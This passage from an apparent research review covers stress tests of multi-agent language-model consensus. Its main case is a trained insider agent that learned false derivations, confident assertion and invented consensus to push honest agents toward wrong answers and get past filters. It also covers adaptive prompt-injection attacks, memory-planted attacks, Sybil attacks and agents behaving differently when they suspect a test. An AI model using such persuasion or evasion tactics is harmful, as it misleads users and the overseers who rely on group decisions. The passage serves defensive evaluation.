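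A second experiment, on open-ended questions, varied the strength of the deceptive agent. The score is the share of answers that a judge prefers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. With Mixtral 8x22B in one second-layer position, the group scored 48.3% when that agent was honest and 43.8% when it was deceptive. With the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in the same position, the scores were 49.2% and 37.9%. The two models were about equally useful as honest members, so most of the difference between the deceptive scores comes from how well the models deceive. The aggregator's model scored 38.1% by itself, so the stronger deceiver eliminated the whole benefit of the group.

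Wolf and colleagues then tested filters against the strongest single attacker. The best filter on the passage questions divides the second layer's three responses into two clusters by their embeddings and discards the smaller cluster. It raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. But if two of the three agents were deceptive, it would probably discard the honest response.

### An insider trained on a simulation of the group

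*Persuasion from Within* uses a trained insider as the adversary. The honest agents run on Qwen3.5-9B and the insider on Qwen3-4B, an older model less than half the size. The insider has access to the honest agents' instructions and transcripts of past debates, but not to the agents' internals.

The researchers first trained another small model to imitate the honest agents. Given everything an honest agent has read, this simulation writes the agent's next argument and answer. The insider then practised against the simulation and received a reward when the simulated agents moved toward a chosen wrong answer. In a real debate, the insider drafts several arguments and sends the one the simulation predicts will work best.

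The simulation closely matched the real agent: after the first round, its answer was the same as the agent's recorded answer 82.7% of the time. The real agent's answers vary from run to run, so a fresh reply from it matched the recorded answer only 84.7% of the time. The simulation was less accurate on turns when an agent changed its answer, where it was right 65.5% of the time. On those turns, a predictor that saw only the agents' answers, and not their arguments, was right 46.1% of the time, so the wording of the arguments helps a lot in predicting who will switch.

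Each attacker took part in 1,200 debates, three for each of 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each debate had three honest agents and one malicious one.

| Malicious agent | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Instructed model, untrained | 61.0% |
| Method of Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% |
| Method of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% |
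| Persuader trained on ranked pairs of messages | 53.5% |
| Persuader trained by reinforcement learning | 42.8% |
| Trained insider, sending its first draft | 31.9% |
| Trained insider, choosing among drafts | 25.4% |

The number of malicious agents is the same in every attacked row, but the accuracy loss ranges from 8 points to more than 43. Suppose a tester requires the group to keep two thirds of its normal accuracy, or 45.9%. The group would meet this requirement against the first four attackers, giving a tolerance threshold of at least one malicious agent, but would fail against the last three, giving a threshold of zero. Since the mechanism and the honest agents are identical throughout, the tester can learn very little about the mechanism from a threshold without a description of the attacker.

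Some of the insider's arguments were crude. In one debate, the question was what Python's sum function returns for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The insider wrote that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12 and claimed that the group had reached a consensus on 12. An honest agent that had correctly answered 10 then wrote that it agreed with the calculation. The researchers list false derivations, confident assertion and invented consensus among the techniques that the insider learned in training.

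The honest agents may have been easier to persuade than those in a typical group. The prompt for one of the three describes it as extremely suggestible, with a strong preference for adopting other agents' answers. This agent alone can't explain the result, because if it had always been wrong and the two neutral agents had kept their normal accuracy, the average would have been about 46%. The neutral agents must have been persuaded too.

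The prompt also limited the agents to an answer and an argument of one to three sentences, which left them little room to reason. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering are less likely to change their initial beliefs. It also found that sharing this reasoning makes a model much more persuasive, so longer messages could help the insider too.

Part of the insider's lead over the strongest earlier attack comes from being tested on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark it trained on. Bozdag and colleagues had trained the earlier persuader on questions about misconceptions. On 50 misconception questions that neither attacker had trained on, the honest agents' accuracy was 20.4% against the earlier persuader and 18.9% against the insider when both used the simulation to choose among drafts, a difference too small to be meaningful. On medical questions, which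 were new to both, the insider was clearly stronger: the honest agents' accuracy was 33.7% against the insider and 44.9% against the earlier persuader.

The monitor described earlier seldom caught the trained insider, but detectors have appeared to work much better against other attacks. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, trained a detector on debates with three earlier kinds of attack and reported that it caught close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds. None of those attacks used a persuader trained against the group.

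### The same method in a game of agreement

The researchers also trained an insider for their game in which agents try to gather at one position on a line. It lowered the share of games that ended in agreement within ten rounds from 45.8% to 14.0%. With the prompted insider described earlier, the share was 32.4%.

Two simple scripts lowered the success rate at least as much as the prompted model did. The rate was 30.4% with an insider that chose random positions and 24.4% with one that always went to the end of the line farthest from the honest agents. An instructed language model is therefore not necessarily a harder test than a simple script.

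Another insider learned only which positions to choose by practising against the simulation, while a separate model, fine-tuned on malicious instructions, wrote the accompanying messages. Together they lowered the success rate to 23.2%. Practising the messages against the simulation as well lowered it by the remaining 9 points, even though honest agents in this game could ignore the messages and compare numbers.

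The insider had trained only in ten-round games with three honest agents, but it also reduced agreement in larger groups with more time. With four honest agents and a limit of 50 rounds, 64.4% of games without an attacker ended in agreement, compared with 35.0% of games with the insider. With eight honest agents, the rates were 55.4% and 38.4%.

### Filters against the trained insider

The three filters from earlier sections needed adapting for debates. Answer options have no order, so the trimming filter drops the one dissenting message whose answer has the least support. The debate version of CP-WBFT measures each agent's confidence from the probabilities its model assigns to the answer, so the insider cannot appear confident just by claiming to be certain. It then hides any message whose sender is less confident than the agent reading it. Self-Anchored Consensus works much as before, with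 a model scoring each message.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy against the trained insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Trimming | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Trimming did best of the three filters but recovered less than half of the loss. It can remove the insider's message when only the insider gives the wrong answer, but once an honest agent repeats that answer, the filter can remove only one of the two messages supporting it. The adapted CP-WBFT probably has a similar weakness, because an honest agent that the insider has convinced may be more confident in the wrong answer than the insider is. The scoring model in Self-Anchored Consensus has to judge the same arguments that persuade the honest agents, so there is little reason to expect it to be much harder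 to fool.

These are results against an insider that had never met the filters. One trained against them might do more damage.

### Turning test transcripts into a defence

The last row of the table comes from *adversarial training*, which changes the honest agents themselves. A stress test already produces most of the material it needs:

1. The researchers ran the insider against the honest agents on training questions and saved everything that each honest agent read.
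2. They looked up the answer that the same agent gave at the same point in a debate on the same question without an attacker.
3. They showed the honest model the attacked conversation again and sampled several replies. A reply was "consistent" if it matched the answer from the debate without an attacker, and "swayed" if it did not.
4. They trained the model to prefer consistent replies to swayed ones.

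For example, if an agent answers B in the normal debate and its sampled replies under attack are B, D, D and B, the training favours a reply with B over one with D. The method used about 5,700 such pairs of the model's own replies and needs no answer key.

It brought accuracy under attack back to 68.8%, almost the level of the untrained agents without an attack. Accuracy also rose from 42.8% to 68.1% against the persuader of Bozdag and colleagues, which was not used in the training. This suggests that the agents learned something more general than how to recognise one insider's style.

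The result is the best of any defence in the study, but the researchers did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents. An attacker with new transcripts could build a new simulation and practise against it, as it did the first time. The 68.8% therefore measures how the agents cope with attacks resembling those they trained on, and an adaptive adversary might find arguments that still work.

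The training may also teach agents to resist honest persuasion, because it rewards an agent for keeping the answer it would have given without the attacker, even if that answer was wrong. An agent could earn this reward by becoming stubborn, but it would then gain nothing from a debate. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, so the training did no visible harm among agents of equal ability. A more revealing test would add a more knowledgeable honest agent and check whether the others still accept its corrections.

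The defence also requires access to the honest agents' models. A company can retrain its own agents, but not agents that outsiders run or models that it can only query.

### Where the attack failed

The researchers put the insider from the number game into groups built on six other models, without retraining it. It was the strongest attacker against four of them. With Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, it lowered the success rate from 95.5% to 20.7%. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the prompted insider did slightly more damage.

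Reinforcement learning clearly failed to make the insider more effective against Gemma-3-12B. Groups built on this model agreed in 94.1% of games without an attack, 75.1% with the insider from before reinforcement learning, and 75.3% with the trained insider. Gemma's high agreement rate without an attack doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-32B started with an even higher rate and still collapsed under attack. Gemma may be harder to persuade in general, or it may only react differently from the Qwen model that the simulation imitated. Training an insider against a simulation of Gemma would help distinguish these explanations.

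Position mattered as well. In the next experiment, five honest agents played the number game for up to 20 rounds with a sixth agent, which was either honest or the insider. Agents could see only their direct neighbours.

| Place of the sixth agent | Agreement if it is honest | Agreement if it is the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Centre of a star | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Ring | 10.9% | 1.7% |
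| Middle of a chain | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| End of a chain | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Edge of a star | 80.4% | 88.1% |

The insider did not reduce agreement in the two positions where it had only one neighbour. At the end of a chain, this means little because the honest agents almost never agreed anyway. In the ring and the middle of the chain, the insider lowered agreement by only about 10 points, but that was more than four fifths of the group's successes.

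The insider's failure at the edge of the star is more informative. The honest agents usually agreed, and the insider could speak only to the central agent, whose prompt told it to be extremely stubborn. The other agents saw only the central agent, so they could agree on its position while it ignored the insider. A suggestible central agent might have passed the insider's influence on to everyone, but the researchers did not test this.

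## What a passed test does not show

When a group fails a stress test, the tester has a transcript of an attack that works. One failure is enough to show a weakness if the attacker used only the powers that the mechanism is supposed to withstand and the group does well without the attack. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it only puts an upper limit on the estimated failure rate against the attackers in the test and does not show what other attackers could do.

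### Tests and guarantees

A Byzantine guarantee means that the honest agents will agree whatever the malicious ones do, as long as at most f agents are malicious and the stated conditions hold. Passing a stress test does not establish this, because the test covers only the strategies tested, while the guarantee also covers strategies nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose an attacker can choose among 1,000 strategies and the mechanism stops all but one. A tester who tries 50 of them at random has a 95% chance of missing the one that works. Repeating those tests thousands of times would narrow the confidence interval without making the tester more likely to find it. The failure rate averaged over all the strategies is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can use it every time.

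The programmer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an AI agent all failed. If future attempts were like those 6,000, fewer than about one in 2,000 would succeed. But the next attacker may be more skilled or know something the others didn't. Willison advises against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Twins can run 44 million scenarios a day and still leave some attacks untested. Bano and colleagues write that the definition of Byzantine behaviour is too vague to allow a principled evaluation. They have no theory of which attacks Twins covers, and don't yet know which timing-based attacks it would miss.

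### Flaws that proofs miss

Proofs have gaps too, and tests are often the way to find them. A proof covers a protocol as written on paper, but the program people run may differ from that protocol. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, validators use several independently written programs, which must all compute the same new state from the same block of transactions. The official specification is itself a Python program, and some of its rules are only implicit. For example, a block is invalid if processing it produces a number too large for 64 bits, but the specification may have no line that checks for this. A developer who rewrites the specification in another language has to notice that the check is missing.

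Jeong, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SpecTrum*, wrote out 104 implicit conditions of this kind and generated inputs aimed at conditions the official tests had not covered. The five major Ethereum programs disagreed in 27 cases. In some of these, they accepted the same block but computed different states, so a test that checked only for acceptance would have missed the disagreement. The official tests had not exposed these differences, though some of the inputs that trigger them may never arise on the live network.

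Coding errors can also undo a protocol's tolerance of malicious nodes. *Agora* (2026) draws on 816 issue reports from four code repositories, 34 of which concerned logic errors in consensus protocols. In one case, the protocol belonged to a family that is supposed to tolerate almost a third of the nodes being malicious, but the program collected certificates from other nodes without checking each one. A single malicious node could stall the group indefinitely by forging a certificate with a very high round number.

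When the agents are language models, the proof's assumptions are a bigger problem than the code. Honest agents can give different outputs for the same input. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that the number of correct validators therefore varies by chance, so the guarantee holds only with some probability.

A designer can still keep part of the guarantee by having ordinary software check the signatures, count the votes and enforce the required lead. A proof can then cover agreement, and conventional testing can be used to find bugs in the software. Stress tests can focus on whether the models' answers are sound, which no existing proof covers.

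### Adaptive adversaries

In machine-learning security, defences have repeatedly passed their designers' tests and then failed tests by other researchers. This happened early on with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen of these published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers had tried attacks adapted to their own defences, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testing with adapted attacks cannot be automated.

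Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

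The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 points on another.

Some of an adaptive attacker's advantage may come from having more attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let an attacking model see how its target had responded and try again, for up to 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 7.9% to 16.8% of the time over all 15 rounds. But an attack with a fixed 1% chance per round would succeed at least once in 15 independent rounds about 14% of the time, without learning anything. To measure adaptation, a tester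 has to give a non-adaptive attacker the same number of attempts. For a deployed system, the total success rate matters more than its cause, and a one-round test would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

These studies attacked single models, but tests of groups show the same pattern. DecentLLMs withstood most role-prompted attacks but few optimised ones. The claim that confidence-weighted voting still works when 85.7% of agents are malicious was based on agents that never lied about their confidence.

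A reasonable default is therefore to assume that the attacker knows the mechanism, can practise against it and has a generous budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on rented hardware. A tester may have good reasons to assume a weaker attacker, for instance if no outsider can query the group, but the result then depends on that restriction remaining in place. How much a passed adaptive test shows also depends on the effort put into the attack, as the thirteen defences of 2020 illustrate.

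### When agents fail together

Stress tests usually fix the number of malicious agents and measure what the group does. In deployment, the number is uncertain, and the overall risk is

P(failure) = Σ P(B = b) × failure rate with b malicious agents,

where the sum runs over every possible b. A tolerance curve supplies only the second factor. The first depends on how agents become malicious, and above all on whether they do so together.

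A tolerance curve does not show how likely an attacker is to compromise more agents than the mechanism tolerates. Suppose a mechanism with ten agents tolerates three malicious ones, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each agent. If the compromises are independent, four or more agents become malicious about 1.3% of the time. If all ten are copies of one model and a single exploit compromises every copy, the attacker exceeds the limit 10% of the time. The expected number of malicious agents is one in both cases, and the tolerance curve is the same.

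Adding agents helps only against independent failures. If each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of failing and the system tolerates 33 failures, the chance of exceeding that limit is below one in ten billion when failures are independent, but it is still 10% when a single exploit works on either all of the agents or none.

Mixing models is the obvious remedy, but its effectiveness depends on the proportions. The table assumes that the attacker has a 10% chance of finding an exploit for each model, independently of the others, and that an exploit compromises every copy of that model.

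| Models in the group of ten | Chance that four or more agents are malicious |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 10% |
| Two models, five copies each | 19% |
| Four models, with three, three, two and two copies | 5.2% |
| Ten different models | 1.3% |

In this setup, running the agents on two models is worse than running them all on one, because an exploit for either model is enough to compromise five agents, more than the mechanism tolerates. Mixing models starts to help once no model runs more than three agents.

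The last three rows also assume that different models fail independently, but measurements of their ordinary errors contradict this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

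Forecasts can also be too high or too low. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

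Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.391, so together they counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so people may also disagree on some of the 51.

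Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

One method of reading the models' judgements from their internal states gave an average error correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The rate of shared errors differed less, at 8.9% and 9.8% respectively, and with another method it was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The formula for shared errors shows why pairing different families has only a small benefit. If both models err on 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from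 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models, from 21 companies, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8%. A calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these failures, and 17 problems are few, but the gap between the predicted and observed rates also appeared in other tests. Chen found that diversity still helps when the models are about equally good.

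For the group of ten, even moderate correlation removes most of the protection. If each agent fails 10% of the time and the correlation between any two is 0.3, the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated failures, gives about a 10% chance that four or more fail together. The risk is as high as with ten copies of one AI model that share an exploit. Chen's result implies that other statistical models with the same pairwise correlation would give different figures.

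All these measurements concern mistakes that models make without an attacker, and an attack may transfer between models more or less easily than a mistake does. There is less evidence on attacks, but some clearly do transfer. In *Persuasion from Within*, the trained insider also succeeded against models it had not encountered in training. Testers could measure transfer directly by running each successful attack against every model in the group and reporting how many it works on.

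### From the test to deployment

Most groups in published tests are small, and their tasks are short, with answers a program can check. People are more likely to rely on a group of agents when answers are hard to check. Honest agents also disagree more on open questions, which makes it easier for an attacker to influence the result, as the tests of free-text answers showed.

Most of the test agents also have no tools and no memory of earlier tasks. If agents read web pages or shared files, an attacker can use these to reach several agents at once without joining the group. An attacker can also plant false information in an agent's memory to take effect later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) examined ten security benchmarks for agents and found none that covers attacks planted in one session and triggered in a later one. Chu proposes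 at least five session changes between planting an attack and triggering it.

If outsiders can join a system, one attacker can create many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. Stress tests that fix N and B do not show what would prevent this. Under the 3B + 1 bound, ten honest agents can withstand four malicious ones, since the total of 14 is more than the required 13. If the attacker adds a fifth fake agent, the total rises to 15, but the bound then requires 16. *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025), which describes a prototype blockchain based on discussion between language models, lists Sybil attacks as an open problem. The design requires unanimity, so a single fake participant might be enough to block a decision.

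Testers also often set f, the number of faults the mechanism is configured to tolerate, to the number they inject. Wang and colleagues did this in their tests of broadcast methods, but a designer can't know the number of faults in advance.

Much of the evidence comes from small open models or models released in 2024 or earlier, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, larger aggregators resisted deception better, but a larger deceiver also did more damage. Replacing every agent with a stronger model improves both the deceivers and the aggregators, and only a new test can show which improve more.

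Stronger models may also recognise that they are in a test. A game about a meaningless number, with a prompt that mentions secret saboteurs, is unlike anything an agent would meet in ordinary work. An honest agent that suspects a test may be unusually vigilant, while a malicious one may soften its attack or treat the conflict as a game. Berdoz and colleagues' comparison of two prompts showed how much a few sentences about the situation can matter. Testers can place the decision inside a realistic task, search the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested, and report runs with such remarks separately. The search won't catch an agent that notices the test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

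### Evidence from deployed systems

Very little evidence comes from systems in use. No published stress test appears to plant malicious agents in a live network of language models that decides by consensus, and well-documented incidents involving malicious agents in such networks are hard to find. *Toward Web 4.0* reviews blockchain designs that replace the usual consensus computation with useful AI work, and notes that none runs on a production blockchain.

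GenLayer is a blockchain project whose validators run language models. In its documentation, *Universal Attacks* describes inputs that could fool many validators' models at once. The project's remedies include choosing validators at random and filtering inputs before they reach the model. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* adds that using diverse models makes one malicious input far less likely to fool several of them. That may be true, but the measurements of shared errors are a reason to test this claim before relying on it.

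Random selection also protects less against a shared exploit than against a targeted bribe, because the attacker needn't know which validators will serve. Suppose 40% of a large pool of validators run a model that a certain input can exploit, and the network picks five validators at random for each decision. Validators running that model then form a majority 32% of the time, and an attacker who can try three times has a 68% chance of getting at least one such majority. GenLayer lets participants appeal a decision, if necessary until all the validators take part, at which point the 40% would be outvoted. Appeals don't help if nobody notices the bad decision and appeals it, or if the exploit works on the models that most validators use.

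In January 2026, GenLayer announced a test network on which developers can measure how validators perform on past transactions. Validators can use different models for different contracts, which could increase model diversity, or reduce it if operators all choose the cheapest model for each job. A test network would be a good place to check which happens and to plant malicious validators.

### What a test report should state

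Wang and colleagues set a useful example in conventional software. They publish their code, configurations and random seeds, and separately record the number of faults the system is set to tolerate and the number injected. They also state that their simulation drops messages at random, so it does not represent an attacker that picks the most damaging messages to suppress.

A report on a group of language models needs somewhat more:

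- The mechanism and the task, including N, B, f, the communication graph, the round limit and the definition of a sound result. It should say whether the testers set f to match B.
- The model and version behind every agent, and how many agents share each one.
- What the attacker could see and do, how the testers built it, and the effort they spent, such as practice runs, model calls and hours of human work. Results for a fixed attacker and an adaptive one belong side by side, as Chu also recommends.
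- Results for each attack separately, with the number of runs, confidence intervals, unfinished runs and the attack-free baseline.
- False alarms, if the mechanism filters or accuses agents. Chu notes that security evaluations seldom report them.
- Evidence that the attack reached the part of the mechanism under test, which the first attack suite for H-CSC did not.
- The prompts, seeds and transcripts, and a list of plausible attacks that the testers did not try.

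Deliberately breaking the mechanism is an easy way to check the test itself. Bano and colleagues gave twins to one more node than their system tolerates, and the tool found conflicting decisions within seconds. A tester of language-model groups could likewise switch off a filter or add more malicious agents than the mechanism is meant to tolerate. If the group still passes, the attack is probably too weak to provide much evidence about the intact mechanism.

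A result in this form might read: "Ten agents built on one model reached a sound decision in 48 of 50 runs (95% interval, 87% to 99%). Two of the agents were malicious and could not equivocate. The attacker knew the voting rule and practised on 10,000 simulated debates. We did not test attacks that compromise every copy of the model."
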